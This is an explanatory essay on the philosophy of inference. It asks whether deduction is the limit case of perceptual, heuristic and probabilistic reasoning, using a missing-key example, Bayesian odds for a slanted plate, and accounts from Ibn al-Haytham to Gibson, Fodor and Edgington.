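# Deduction as the limit case of inference, and whether it adds new information

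## What does it mean for an inference to leave something open?

Inference is the process by which a person or system draws a conclusion from information. A doctor who infers an illness from a set of symptoms can be right about every symptom and still be wrong about the illness. A geometer may infer from what she knows about a triangle that two of its angles are equal. She cannot go wrong in the same way, because the angles must be equal if her premises are true. Philosophers call reasoning like hers deduction, and they usually contrast it with the much larger body of reasoning in which correct information can lead to a false conclusion.

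In *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction*, the philosopher Dutilh Novaes traces the prestige of deduction to two Greek models, Euclid's *Elements* for mathematics and Aristotle's *Posterior Analytics* for the sciences. Both start from a few supposedly self-evident truths and derive the rest step by step. The method promised certainty but also drew criticism. Descartes disliked scholastic logic, and in the twentieth century the logician Jaakko Hintikka took up the worry that deduction never gives anyone new information, since the premises already guarantee the conclusion.

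### Implication and inference

An argument consists of premises, the statements a reasoner starts from, and a conclusion. A *valid deduction* is an argument whose conclusion cannot be false if all its premises are true. The premises need not be true or even sensible. For example, "All cows are blue, and all blue things are stone, so all cows are stone" is valid, though Dutilh Novaes expects any class of high-school students to be mildly indignant at hearing it praised. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* uses the textbook term *sound* for a valid argument with true premises. To show that an argument is invalid, one describes a counterexample, a situation in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false.

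*Implication* is the relation between premises and a conclusion that follows from them, and it holds whether or not anyone notices it. Inference is something a person does, well or badly. Melis (2026) points out in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology* that one can easily occur without the other. A mathematician can work through a complicated valid proof and remain unsure of the result because she doubts a premise or a step. Nearly everyone is almost certain that the sun will rise tomorrow, though they don't reach that conclusion by deduction. Feeling certain is therefore a poor guide to whether the premises leave anything open.

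Dutilh Novaes gives an extreme example of implication without useful inference. Someone writes down the axioms of arithmetic and concludes Fermat's last theorem in a single step, though the theorem went unproved for centuries until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. The argument has no counterexample, so it preserves truth as well as any argument could. But no mathematician would accept it as a proof, because it doesn't show how the axioms guarantee the theorem.

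What counts as inferring is less settled. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, starts from Gilbert Harman's phrase "reasoned change in view", which means adding or giving up beliefs as a result of reasoning. In Boghossian's example, he wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet. This reasoning is conscious and voluntary, though quick and nearly effortless. Boghossian deliberately leaves aside automatic processing below awareness. A wider sense of the word counts any move from information to a conclusion, which includes that processing and allows the possibility that seeing is a kind of inferring.

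### Underdetermination

Information *underdetermines* an answer when it is compatible with more than one. In a standard example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, someone spends $10 on apples and oranges, at $1 an apple and $2 an orange. They can't have bought six oranges, which would cost $12. But assuming they bought at least one of each, they could have bought one orange and eight apples, two and six, three and four, or four and two, for a total of six to nine pieces. The prices and the amount spent are correct, but they don't determine which of these the person bought. If we also knew that the person bought seven pieces of fruit, we could deduce that they bought three oranges and four apples.

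Often no such fact is available. Many different curves pass through any finite set of points on a graph, so no finite number of measurements gives the curve by deduction alone. Lipton (2000) says in *Inference to the Best Explanation* that most evidence is like this. When Sherlock Holmes concludes from fingerprints and bloodstains that Moriarty committed the crime, he is not deducing, since somebody else could have left the same traces. Lipton nonetheless thinks Holmes is right to draw the conclusion, because Moriarty's guilt would explain the traces better than anyone else's would. An inference can therefore be reasonable even when the evidence underdetermines it. That leaves the questions of how people in fact choose among the answers their evidence permits, and what justifies them in choosing that way.

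### The missing key

We can count the possibilities that remain open in a smaller case than Moriarty's. A key is in the drawer, the coat or the car, and if it is in the car, the garage is locked. The key is not in the drawer and the garage is not locked, so the key is in the coat.

An *alternative* is a way things might be that a reasoner has not yet ruled out. Someone looking for this key needs to find out where it is and what state the garage is in. Three possible places and two possible states give six combinations, and at the start all six are alternatives.

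| Place of the key | Garage | Premise that excludes the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer | locked | It is not in the drawer |
| Drawer | not locked | It is not in the drawer |
| Coat | locked | The garage is not locked |
| Coat | not locked | None |
| Car | locked | The garage is not locked |
| Car | not locked | If it is in the car, the garage is locked |

The conditional about the car removes one combination, the key in the car with the garage unlocked, and leaves five. The premise that the key is not in the drawer removes two more, leaving coat and locked, coat and not locked, and car and locked. The premise that the garage is not locked removes two of these, leaving only the coat with the garage unlocked. The conclusion, "it is in the coat", removes none, because it is already true in the one combination left.

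The order of the premises does not affect the result, though it can change how many combinations each one removes. If the searcher learns about the garage first, that fact removes three combinations instead of two. Every premise is necessary, because dropping any one of them allows a counterexample. Without the conditional, for instance, the key could be in the car with the garage open.

A valid deduction "leaves nothing open" only in the sense that it rules out the falsity of its own conclusion. It can leave everything else open. Suppose the searcher had simply looked in the drawer and the car and found no key in either. Two combinations would remain, one with the garage locked and one with it unlocked. The key is in the coat in both, so "it is in the coat" would follow just as strictly.

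The number six also depends on how finely one divides the possibilities, since the key might be in the coat's left pocket or its right. Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, allows that possibilities need only be specific enough for the purpose at hand. They are specific enough if splitting them further would make no difference to anything under discussion. Neither the premises about the key nor the conclusion mentions pockets, so the coat can count as one place.

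The six also leave out the possibility that the key fell down a drain. Lewis defines knowledge as the elimination of every possibility in which the thing known is false, except the possibilities we are properly ignoring. He compares this to a drinker who says that every glass is empty, so it is time for another round, and who does not mean every glass in the world. In the argument about the key, the first premise states the restriction explicitly. Someone who thinks the key may have fallen down a drain doubts that premise, but the argument is still valid.

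The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* (2014) calls this way of thinking information as range. A state of information is the range of possibilities compatible with it, and to learn something is to shrink that range. In an example the entry takes from the logician Johan van Benthem, a waiter brings an espresso and a soda to a table for two and asks who ordered the soda. The answer reduces two possibilities to one, so he gives the espresso to the other person without asking. In information theory, the reduction would be measured in bits, but for a waiter or a lost key it is enough to count the possibilities.

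### A glimpse and a habit

This time the searcher knows only that the key is in one of the three places. Passing the coat, she sees something key-shaped poking out of the pocket and takes it for the key. This is a *perceptual inference*, which settles what someone sees or hears when the signal could have several causes. A bottle opener at the right angle would have looked the same. Under Lewis's strict test, experience leaves a possibility open if the person's experience and memory in it would be exactly what they actually are. The glimpse therefore eliminates none of the six combinations, since a bottle opener might be in the coat in any of them.

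Or she sees nothing, remembers that the key is usually in the coat, and concludes that it is there today. This is a *heuristic inference*, a quick conclusion based on a rule of thumb that is usually but not always right. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) has the same form: most people living in Chelsea are rich, John lives in Chelsea, so John is rich. John may belong to the minority who aren't rich, and the key may be in the drawer today.

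Conclusions of this sort can lose their support without any of the earlier information turning out false. If the searcher remembers that she wore a different coat yesterday, "it is usually in the coat" is still true but now gives her little reason to think the key is there. Philosophers call such reasoning *defeasible*. Dutilh Novaes explains that valid deduction is not defeasible because its conclusion holds in every situation in which the premises hold. A further premise can only narrow that set of situations or leave it unchanged, so the conclusion still holds in all those that remain. If the searcher has deduced that the key is in the coat and then finds the pockets empty, she has learned that one of her premises was false.

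An argument's wording does not show whether it is deductive or inductive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example: it has rained every day so far this month; if it has, then it will probably rain today; so it will probably rain today. Despite the "probably", the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The same article finds no agreement among textbooks on how to distinguish deductive from inductive arguments. One popular proposal goes by what the arguer believes or intends. "Dom Pérignon is a champagne, so it is made in France" then counts as deductive if the speaker thinks the premise guarantees the conclusion, because champagne comes only from the Champagne region. It counts as inductive if the speaker uses "champagne" for any fizzy wine and thinks the premise is merely a good reason for the conclusion. Validity does not depend on intentions in this way. Once it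 is clear what the premises are, validity depends only on whether they leave an alternative to the conclusion.

It is harder to establish what a reasoner has excluded in her own mind, and this is an old difficulty. Floridi's *Scepticism, Animal Rationality and the Fortune of Chrysippus' Dog* traces the history of an example from the Stoic Chrysippus, in which a hunting dog comes to a place where three roads meet. The dog sniffs at two of them, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. Chrysippus credited it with implicitly reasoning that its quarry had taken one of the three roads, had not taken the first or the second, and so had taken the third. Plutarch thought this ridiculous, since tracks and scent were enough to guide the dog without any disjunctions.

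Psychologists have since had the same dispute over experiments with cups. In Josep Call's test with great apes, which Melis describes, the animal sees food go behind a screen that hides two cups, and then sees that one cup is empty. Many apes go straight to the other. In a 2023 replication, chimpanzees chose correctly in 95 per cent of trials. Yet a chimpanzee might have guessed that the food was in one cup, seen that it was empty and guessed again, with no thought that the food *had* to be in the second. An observer can see that the premises exclude every alternative, but the chimpanzee's choice does not show that it has excluded them.

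### Three questions

It is unclear whether the glimpse, the habit and the deduction belong on one scale. Such a scale would rank them by how much they leave open, with valid deduction as the limit case in which no alternative to the conclusion remains. Counting the remaining combinations would not be enough, because neither the glimpse nor the habit ruled out any of the six, yet each gave the searcher a reason to try the coat first. The scale would also have to weigh the alternatives, and it might still group together processes as different as tracking a scent and arguing by exclusion.

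Earlier steps in a deduction can settle later ones. The searcher can reason that since the garage is not locked, the key is not in the car, and since it is in neither the car nor the drawer, it is in the coat. She never has a choice about what to conclude, and she never has to suppose anything she does not know. Other deductions seem to require trying out a supposition to see where it leads.

A further question is whether the conclusion adds new information. Once the searcher has all the premises, only one combination remains, and concluding "it is in the coat" rules out nothing more. If learning means narrowing a range of possibilities, she learns nothing by drawing the conclusion. But a person can know all the premises and still be searching the car. Dutilh Novaes remarks that each step of a proof may be simple and not very informative, while a long enough chain of steps reaches a conclusion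 that is far from trivial. If no single step rules out a possibility, it is hard to say where in the chain the information enters.

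## In what sense is perception an inference?

When the searcher took a shape in a coat pocket for her key, she went beyond the information in the light that reached her eyes. Theorists of vision have held for about a thousand years that all seeing works this way, and many of them have called it inference. If they mean this literally, perception and deduction are the same kind of process and differ in how much they leave open, but if they mean it only as a comparison, a scale from perception to proof mixes two different kinds of thing.

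### One image, many objects

A round plate on a table usually casts an elliptical image in the eye because it is seen at a slant. If the plate slants away from the viewer by an angle θ and is far enough away for perspective to make no difference, the image has an aspect ratio (short axis divided by long axis) of cos θ. The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so a plate slanted by 60 degrees casts an image half as high as it is wide. An oval dish half as high as it is wide casts the same image when it faces the viewer squarely.

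Every case between these two also fits. An object with aspect ratio *a*, tilted by an angle θ about its long axis, casts an image with aspect ratio *a* × cos θ. The image fixes this product at 0.5 but does not determine *a* or θ.

| Slant | Cosine of the slant | Aspect ratio of the object |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 1 (a circle) |

The shopper's $10 was consistent with only four purchases, because fruit comes in whole pieces. But slant can take any value, so infinitely many objects fit the image.

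*Perception as Unconscious Inference* (Hatfield, 2001) describes the same difficulty for size and colour. The angle an object fills at the eye depends on both its size and its distance, so a one-metre post ten metres away fills the same angle as a two-metre post twenty metres away. The light a surface sends to the eye depends on both the illumination and the share the surface reflects. A surface that reflects 40 per cent of 100 units of light sends the eye 40 units, and so does one that reflects 80 per cent of 50 units.

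If the viewer knew that the plate was slanted by 60 degrees, she could deduce that it was circular, because dividing the image's aspect ratio of 0.5 by the cosine of 60 degrees, which is also 0.5, gives an aspect ratio of 1. But she would have to estimate the slant from shading, texture and the difference between her two eyes' views, and each of these cues can have more than one cause.

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how a choice among the candidates could still be reasonable. For simplicity, suppose there are only two, the slanted circle and the oval facing the viewer. Suppose also that round objects outnumber oval ones by 9 to 1 in places like this, so the *prior odds* are 9 to 1 for the circle. The *likelihood ratio* compares how probable the image is on each hypothesis. If the image is three times as probable when the object is oval, the ratio is 1 to 3 against the circle.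 There is some reason for a ratio like this, because the oval would cast roughly this image over a wider range of positions. Tilting the oval by 10 degrees changes the image's aspect ratio only from 0.5 to 0.49, while tilting the circle by a further 10 degrees reduces it to 0.34.

Multiplying the two gives 9/1 × 1/3 = 3/1. The odds are now 3 to 1 for the circle, a probability of 75 per cent. The image alone favours the oval, and the circle is more probable only because circles are so common. With prior odds of 2 to 1, the result would be 2 to 3, and the oval would be more probable. Further evidence could strengthen the case for the circle. If the pattern on the plate looked squashed in a way that is ten times as probable for a slanted circle, and this cue were independent of the outline, the odds would rise to 30 to 1. But the oval would remain possible unless some of the evidence could not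 have come from an oval.

### Unnoticed judgments

Ibn al-Haytham, who wrote his *Optics* around 1030 and whom Latin authors called Alhazen, thought that sight receives only light and colour. In Hatfield's account, Ibn al-Haytham assigned everything else to a faculty of judgment, which combines the visual angle with information about distance to give an object's size. People do not notice these judgments because they are quick and habitual. He considered them equivalent to syllogisms carried out without words. He compared them to hearing someone exclaim "How effective this sword is!" and understanding at once that the sword is sharp, with the help of the premise that every effective sword is sharp.

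The argument about the sword is valid, so on this model a perceptual mistake comes from a false premise, such as a general rule, learned from experience, that has exceptions.

Descartes thought that infants acquire the habit of judging size and distance from the images in their eyes, and that the intellect makes these judgments in the same way as an adult's deliberate ones. He also saw a difficulty, which is that a straight stick half in water still looks bent to an adult who has felt along it and knows it is straight. In 1709 George Berkeley went further and denied that people reason from lines and angles when they look at things, because most people know no optics and are never conscious of any lines and angles. He thought the feeling in the eye muscles comes to suggest a distance simply because the two have often occurred together. Hatfield finds part of this argument weak, because nobody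 notices Berkeley's associations either.

The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz gave the modern theory its name, *unconscious inference*, in 1867. He combined the view that perception is inference with the view that it is association. On his account, an observer learns by moving and touching that light on the right side of the retina comes from the left, and she applies this as a general premise to each new sensation. Helmholtz compared the learning to testing hypotheses in science. But he thought the mind draws such conclusions by associating ideas, so the observer needs no concept of an angle or a retina.

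Later theorists separated them again. The psychologist Irvin Rock argued in 1983 that perceivers unconsciously deduce an object's size from its visual angle, its distance and a rule connecting the two, using something like predicate logic. He thought that when the stimulus is ambiguous, they look for the best explanation of it. Rock had to explain why conscious knowledge makes so little difference to what we perceive. In the Gelb effect, a black disc in an otherwise dark room looks white if a spotlight falls on it alone. Moving a piece of white paper into the beam removes the illusion, but the disc looks white again as soon as the paper is gone, even though the viewer now knows it is black. Rock concluded that perception has its own rules and concepts, separate from those of conscious thought. The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed something similar with his mental *modules*, specialised systems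 that work without access to most of what a person knows. Hatfield points out that Rock and Fodor therefore had to describe a second reasoning system and account for its abilities, whereas Ibn al-Haytham could rely on one faculty of judgment for everything.

Many recent theorists say that this system follows Bayes' rule. Kiefer (2017), in *Literal Perceptual Inference*, describes an early model that Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski published in 1983, a network of units that are each either on or off. A unit that is on represents a hypothesis as true. The probability that a unit is on is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the unit's total input. If the unit's threshold supplies the logarithm of the prior odds and its connection to the evidence supplies the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, this formula is Bayes' rule in another form. For the circle, x is ln 9 + ln ⅓, or 2.20 − 1.10 = 1.10,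 and the formula gives 0.75, the same probability we got by multiplying the odds. In a large network, many hypotheses depend on each other in this way, and the units keep switching until the whole set fits the input and is as consistent as it can be.

The calculation is only part of the inference, because it started with the circle and the oval as candidates, and Bayes' rule does not explain where candidates come from. Cavanagh (2025) argues in *Unconscious Inference* that the main job of visual inference is to generate hypotheses, including quite unexpected ones. In one of his examples, a beach photograph shows a torso, its head out of sight, lying near somebody else's head. Many viewers first see one person whose head has come off and fallen in the sand, and then realise that there are two people. The first interpretation would not be near the top of any list of common sights.

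### Peirce's limiting case

In a 1903 lecture, *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held that perceptual judgment is the extreme case of abduction, and that no sharp line separates the two. *Abduction* was his word for adopting a hypothesis because it would explain something. He gave it a fixed form: a surprising fact C is observed; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that A is true.

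Peirce's evidence came mostly from pictures. His father once drew a winding line that looked like a stone wall when it was complete. An outline drawing of a flight of steps seems to show them from above and then suddenly from below. In each case, an interpretation seems to be part of what the viewer sees. Peirce added that such an illusion at first seems beyond rational criticism, but weakens and finally stops after many repetitions. He therefore considered illusions links between abduction and perception. He also noted that proofreaders are well paid because ordinary readers see the correct word where there is a misprint.

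The one difference Peirce allowed between perceptual and abductive judgments is whether we can conceive of denying them. Someone can always question a hypothesis. But if Peirce judges a patch to be plainly red, he cannot conceive of another man having the same visual impression, attending to it carefully and judging it clearly not red. He admitted that this test is unreliable, because people may later be able to conceive what they cannot conceive now. Nobody can therefore be absolutely sure that a given judgment is perceptual and not abductive, which fits his claim that no sharp line separates the two.

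Peirce's limiting case differs from deduction, though the two are easy to confuse because in both the thinker seems to have no alternative. The woman who sees a circular plate cannot, at that moment, see it as an oval. But the image is still compatible with an oval, so she could be mistaken even if all her evidence is true. In a valid deduction, true premises rule out a false conclusion, whether or not the reasoner can imagine an alternative. Peirce's scale therefore ranks judgments by how far a person can question them, and even a judgment she cannot question may be false.

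### Does the light leave anything open?

All these accounts assume that the signal is too poor to settle what caused it. The psychologist James J. Gibson rejected this assumption. He objected that theorists had studied a motionless eye and a single image, while real perceivers move through light that is full of structure. As they move, patterns in the light change in ways that depend on the surfaces around them. He argued that perceivers pick up these regularities, or *invariants*, without inference or memory.

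The plate example supports his objection. Suppose the viewer raises her head so that her line of sight shifts by 30 degrees. If the plate is a circle, its slant falls from 60 degrees to 30 and the image's aspect ratio rises to 0.87. If it is an oval that was facing her, its slant rises from 0 to 30 degrees and the ratio falls to 0.43. The movement therefore lets her tell apart two shapes that she could not distinguish from a single image. But this works only if the object kept its shape while she moved, and even a theorem by Shimon Ullman about recovering shapes from several views assumes that the objects are rigid.

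The best-known reply came from Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981), in *How direct is visual perception?*. They first asked what can count as an invariant. One could say that people recognise shoes by picking up the property of being a shoe, which all shoes share, and that the art expert Bernard Berenson recognised genuine Leonardos by picking up the property of being a genuine Leonardo. One could explain the recognition of anything in this way, so such explanations explain nothing. If "picking up" is to mean something definite, there must be a limit on what can be picked up, and for vision Fodor and Pylyshyn set the limit at certain properties of the light.

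Fodor and Pylyshyn supported this with cases in which light and objects do not vary together. Normally they do, so each carries information about the other. A hologram reproduces the light without the objects, and people see objects. In a dark room the objects are there without the light, and people see nothing. Seeing the room therefore depends on detecting the light, and Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that perceivers must infer the room from it. They made a similar argument about error. A bird flies into a window, although the same light might have been enough for a human to notice the glass. The difference must therefore lie in what each does with the light, and humans know more about windows.

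The hologram shows that light comes between the perceiver and the objects, but not that she infers the objects from the light. Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed, as they thought Gibson did, that perceptual knowledge could come only from direct pickup or inference. But it could also come from Berkeley's associations, or from a mechanism that turns patterns of light into percepts without representing any premises. Gibson's followers have not accepted the argument from error either. Favela and Chemero maintain that the alleged problem of illusion disappears once one considers how a creature engages with what its surroundings allow it to do.

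Ambiguous pictures are harder for Gibson to explain. The light from the drawing of the steps stays the same while the steps flip over, so the light alone cannot determine which way up they look. Cavanagh makes this point against direct perception and adds that nobody has yet convincingly explained how the brain could do what Gibson describes. Gibson thought such pictures were unrepresentative of ordinary seeing. He may be right that the light leaves few alternatives for a moving observer in daylight, but he would still need to explain what happens when the light does underdetermine the scene.

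### Whose inference?

At least some of the time, then, something resolves the ambiguity in the light. Kiefer argues that this is inference in the full sense of the word. He builds on Harman's idea that reasoning is a change in view, which makes a person's whole set of beliefs fit together better while changing as little as possible. Harman also denied that there is any distinctively deductive kind of inference. Kiefer requires that the change be rational, meaning that it tends to lead from truths to truths. A perceiver meets this condition when she uses the image and what she knows about plates to arrive at "circle".

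Kiefer answers each of the usual objections to calling perception an inference. Inference need not be conscious, since someone can stop work on a hard problem and wake from a nap with the solution. It need not be deliberate, because people sometimes draw unwelcome conclusions in spite of themselves. It is not the opposite of association, because the strength of a simple induction such as "it's raining, so the streets are wet" depends on how often rain and wet streets go together, and the strength of an association depends on the same thing. And a visual experience can be inferred even though it is more like a picture than a sentence, if the picture can be broken down into many small claims that are each true or false, such as a claim about how bright a certain point is.

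Ludwig and Munroe, in *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement*, set stricter conditions. An account of inference has to distinguish it from association, allow for bad inferences and make inferring something a person does. Boghossian's proposal, which they think helps with all three, requires the reasoner to take her premises to support her conclusion and to draw the conclusion for that reason. Ludwig and Munroe adopt a loose version, in which being disposed to treat the step as correct is enough. Even this version requires a reasoner when somebody sees a plate, and the theorists they criticise say that the perceiver has no access to the process. A *homunculus*, a little reasoner inside the visual system, would then have to do the taking, and it would need concepts such as angle, distance and multiplication. But having a concept means being able to use it in many settings,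 and nothing in the visual system can use the concept of an angle for anything except seeing.

They add that if another set of inner reasoners explains what the homunculus does, the explanation never ends, and that if a mechanism that makes no inferences explains it, the same kind of mechanism could have explained seeing without the homunculus. This half of the argument is less persuasive, because a pocket calculator adds even though we can describe its circuits without mentioning addition. Ludwig and Munroe would answer that the voltages in a calculator stand for numbers only because of what its designers and users do with it, and that nobody uses the visual system in this way.

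They would let psychologists keep talking about inference, and they borrow the psychologist Egon Brunswik's word *ratiomorphic* for a process that has the form of reasoning without its content. Treating vision this way yields correct predictions. If perceived size depends on visual angle multiplied by apparent distance, false cues to distance should make things look the wrong size. They do in the Ponzo illusion, where the upper of two equal bars drawn across a receding railway track looks longer.

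Much of this argument does not apply to Kiefer's view, because Ludwig and Munroe aim it at inferences made by a subsystem. They set aside the idea that the perceiver herself makes the inferences, because small children and animals see well without the necessary concepts. But Kiefer attributes the inference to the perceiver and denies that it takes place in a sealed module. He still has to meet their demand that bad inferences remain possible, since on his definition inference is rational by nature. He suggests that people who reason badly often reason correctly about the wrong problem. A viewer who ignored how common round plates are would in effect set the prior odds at 1 to 1 and end up with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the oval. For Kiefer, that is sound reasoning from a false starting point. This handles one kind of error neatly, but he acknowledges that it needs more defence than he gives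 it.

Bayesian models raise a further problem, because they end in probabilities and seeing does not. Nobody sees a plate as 75 per cent likely to be circular. Modellers usually add a rule that chooses the percept with the best expected result, weighing how bad each mistake would be. Ludwig and Munroe object that choosing by such a rule is no longer judging what is there. If taking an oval for a circle were four times as bad as the opposite mistake, "circle" would have an expected loss of 0.25 × 4 = 1 and "oval" a loss of 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so the rule would choose the oval although the circle was three times as probable. Ludwig and Munroe compare the rule to Pascal's wager, which gives a reason for believing in God without giving evidence that God exists.

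It is unclear how far apart the two sides are. The philosopher Michael Rescorla defends the reality of unconscious Bayesian inferences in the same volume as Ludwig and Munroe. But according to a review of the volume, *Inference and Consciousness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he treats current models as idealised starting points for better explanations, a view Ludwig and Munroe could accept. The answer may also differ between senses. Casser (2025), in *Pain without inference*, grants that inferential processing is a foundational assumption about perception in cognitive science, but argues that the processing behind pain does not fit it.

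### Seeing and rules of thumb

The searcher's habit of looking in the coat first is much like seeing a circle, because her rule of thumb plays the same role as the prior odds for round plates. Kiefer mentions the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's view that people often replace a hard problem with an easier one that tends to give the right answer in familiar surroundings. The Ponzo illusion seems to be a visual case of this, since converging lines are a reliable sign of distance outdoors but not on paper.

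One difference is that the searcher is aware of her rule and can state it, whereas nobody can report the odds behind seeing a plate. Cavanagh estimates that visual inferences have between a tenth and a third of a second, before the viewer is aware of anything, and thinks that conscious deliberation would be too slow and would obscure the scene with detail. The contrast is not complete, because people also follow rules of thumb that they couldn't state.

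The two differ more clearly in how much control a person has. The searcher can decide to try the drawer first, while a person with open eyes can't decide not to see the plate. For Peirce, self-control distinguishes reasoning from forming perceptual judgments. Philosophers widely assume that perception happens to people and is not something they do, though Zięba (2026) defends a view that contradicts this.

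Perception and reasoning also differ in what can revise them. The searcher gave up the rule after remembering wearing another coat. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads pointing in or out make two equal lines look unequal, and measuring the lines changes what a viewer believes but not how they look. Cavanagh describes a picture of a horse whose middle is hidden behind a blue rectangle and whose two ends are much too far apart. Because the outlines on either side line up, viewers see a single, absurdly long horse, although they have never seen one before. New light reaching the eye can still change what people see, as the white paper does in the Gelb effect. Knowledge has much less influence, though Kiefer points to evidence that activity in frontal parts of the brain affects the recognition of objects.

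Laukaityte and Colombo (2025), in *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems*, treat such differences as matters of degree. They count a transition between representations as an inference if one can evaluate it as more or less rational, given what matters to the organism. They place transitions on a continuum from mere causal processes to conscious reasoning in words. Paul Bello objected in a comment on their post that deliberate reasoners have abilities that other systems lack altogether, such as manipulating premises according to rules, and that he did not see how a spectrum could accommodate this.

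Awareness, control and openness to revision describe how a person reaches a conclusion and what happens to it afterwards, not how much the evidence leaves open. Someone who worked out the odds for the plate on paper would be aware of each step and could stop at any point, but she would still conclude that there was a one in four chance the plate was an oval.

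## Is deduction the case in which no alternative is left?

More evidence can make it less and less likely that the plate is an oval, and deduction might be the limit of this process, where the probability reaches zero. The *limit thesis* holds that every inference leaves its conclusion open to some degree, which is zero for a valid deduction.

David Hume would have rejected the limit thesis. He wrote in 1739 that knowledge and probability are so contrary in nature that they "cannot well run insensibly" into each other. *Coherence of Inferences* (Silva 2023) cites the remark as one of many signs that philosophers of the time identified knowledge with certainty. If the thesis is right, knowledge and probability do run into each other, and we should be able to see this in a single example.

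### Loosening the rule about the garage

Suppose the searcher has ruled out the drawer, thinks the key is equally likely to be in the coat or the car, and then sees that the garage is unlocked. In the original argument, the garage was always locked if the key was in the car. Now the probability that the garage is unlocked is 0.05 if the key is in the car and 0.5 if it is in the coat.

By Bayes' rule, seeing the unlocked garage multiplies the odds for the coat by 0.5/0.05, which is 10. The odds were 1 to 1 and are now 10 to 1, so the probability of the coat is 10/11, or about 0.91. If the exceptions are rarer, the probability is higher.

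| Chance of an unlocked garage if the key is in the car | Probability of the coat, starting from even odds | Probability of the coat, starting from 99 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row is the original deduction, and the numbers in the rows above approach it smoothly. The last column shows that the searcher's odds before she looked at the garage affect the answer in every row except the bottom one, where they make no difference as long as she gave the coat some chance.

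### Probability 1 and validity

A conclusion can have a probability of 1 without following from anything. A searcher who is simply convinced that her key is in the coat gives the coat a probability of 1, but her conviction does not make any argument valid. Even a well-founded probability of 1 does not always guarantee the conclusion. If someone picks a point at random along a ruler, the probability of missing the exact midpoint is 1, because there are infinitely many points, but she could still hit it. If the limit thesis means only that deduction gives conclusions a probability of 1, it does not distinguish deduction from these cases.

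A stronger version does. On this version, the conclusion of a valid argument has probability 1 under *every* assignment of probabilities that makes the premises certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) reports that in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", all valid arguments meet this condition, and no others do.

If an argument about the key and the garage is valid, none of the six combinations makes its premises true and its conclusion false, so if the premises are certain, the conclusion is too. If the argument is invalid, at least one combination does, and someone could assign that combination a probability of 1. The premises would then be certain and the conclusion would have a probability of 0.

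This saves the thesis, but the scale then has no intermediate values unless a reasoner supplies the weights. On their own, the facts that the key is not in the drawer and that the garage is not locked leave both the coat and the car open, so someone could consistently give the car a probability of 1. The same holds for the conclusion of every invalid argument with consistent premises, however persuasive the argument is. Values such as 0.91 and 0.98 depend on how likely the searcher thinks the exceptions are, while the value 1 for a valid argument depends only on its premises and conclusion.

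Some philosophers have tried to find weights that do not depend on the reasoner. Kiefer mentions Rudolf Carnap, who in 1950 described degrees of inductive support as partial implications. The simplest proposal gives every combination equal weight. Two combinations fit the two facts about the key, so the coat gets 1/2. But if we count the coat's left and right pockets as separate places, three combinations fit, and the coat gets 2/3. The degree of support therefore depends on how finely we divide the possibilities, while validity does not, because a finer division cannot create an alternative when none is left.

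### New evidence

Valid deductions also differ from probable inferences in that no further information can undo them. This follows from how evidence changes the odds, so it need not be a difference in kind. Suppose the searcher remembers that she wore a different coat yesterday, which is 20 times as probable if the key is in the car as if it is in the coat. This divides the odds for the coat by 20. If they were 10 to 1, they fall to 1 to 2, and the probability of the coat drops from 0.91 to 0.33. If they were 500 to 1, they fall to 25 to 1, and the probability is still 0.96. If the probability of the car was 0, it stays at 0, and the probability of the coat stays at 1.

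The closer a conclusion is to certainty, the more evidence it takes to overturn it, and at certainty no amount is enough. A limit thesis therefore explains why deduction is not defeasible. But the explanation relies on a property that appears only at the limit, since strong enough evidence would still overturn a conclusion with odds of 500 to 1 in its favor.

Bayes' rule gives no result when the evidence contradicts the premises. If the searcher finds the coat's pockets empty, every combination has a probability of 0, and she has nothing left to compare until she gives up her certainty about one of the premises.

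### How much doubt a valid argument can pass on

Most people are less than certain of their premises. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, describes a student, John, who reads on a noticeboard that either Dullard or Bright will give the logic lecture. He meets Bright hurrying the other way, concludes that the lecturer will be Dullard, and goes to the pub. His friend Mary objects that the notice may be wrong and that Bright may have been lying. The conclusion is therefore more likely to be false than either premise, and Mary doubts that logic is any use to people whose information is uncertain.

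A theorem limits how much worse the conclusion can be. Let the *uncertainty* of a statement be the probability that it is false, or 1 minus its probability. The uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot be greater than the sum of the uncertainties of its premises:

U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + U(premise 2) + … + U(premise n)

The proof is short. If the argument is valid, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one premise is false is never more than the sum of the probabilities that each is false. Edgington illustrates the case of two premises with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, which represent the premises' probabilities. Laid lengthwise in the box, the matches must overlap by at least 0.7, and the overlap represents the probability that both premises are true.

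Patrick Suppes proved this result in 1966, and the philosopher Ernest Adams later made it the basis of his work on probability and logic. If two premises each have a probability of 0.9, a conclusion that follows validly from them has a probability of at least 0.8. If John is 99 per cent sure of each of his two premises, he should be at least 98 per cent sure that Dullard is lecturing. The argument about the key has four premises, counting the one that lists the three places, so if each has a probability of 0.95, the probability that the key is in the coat is at least 0.8. But if a hundred premises each have a probability of 0.99, their total uncertainty is 1, and they don't guarantee the conclusion any probability above 0.

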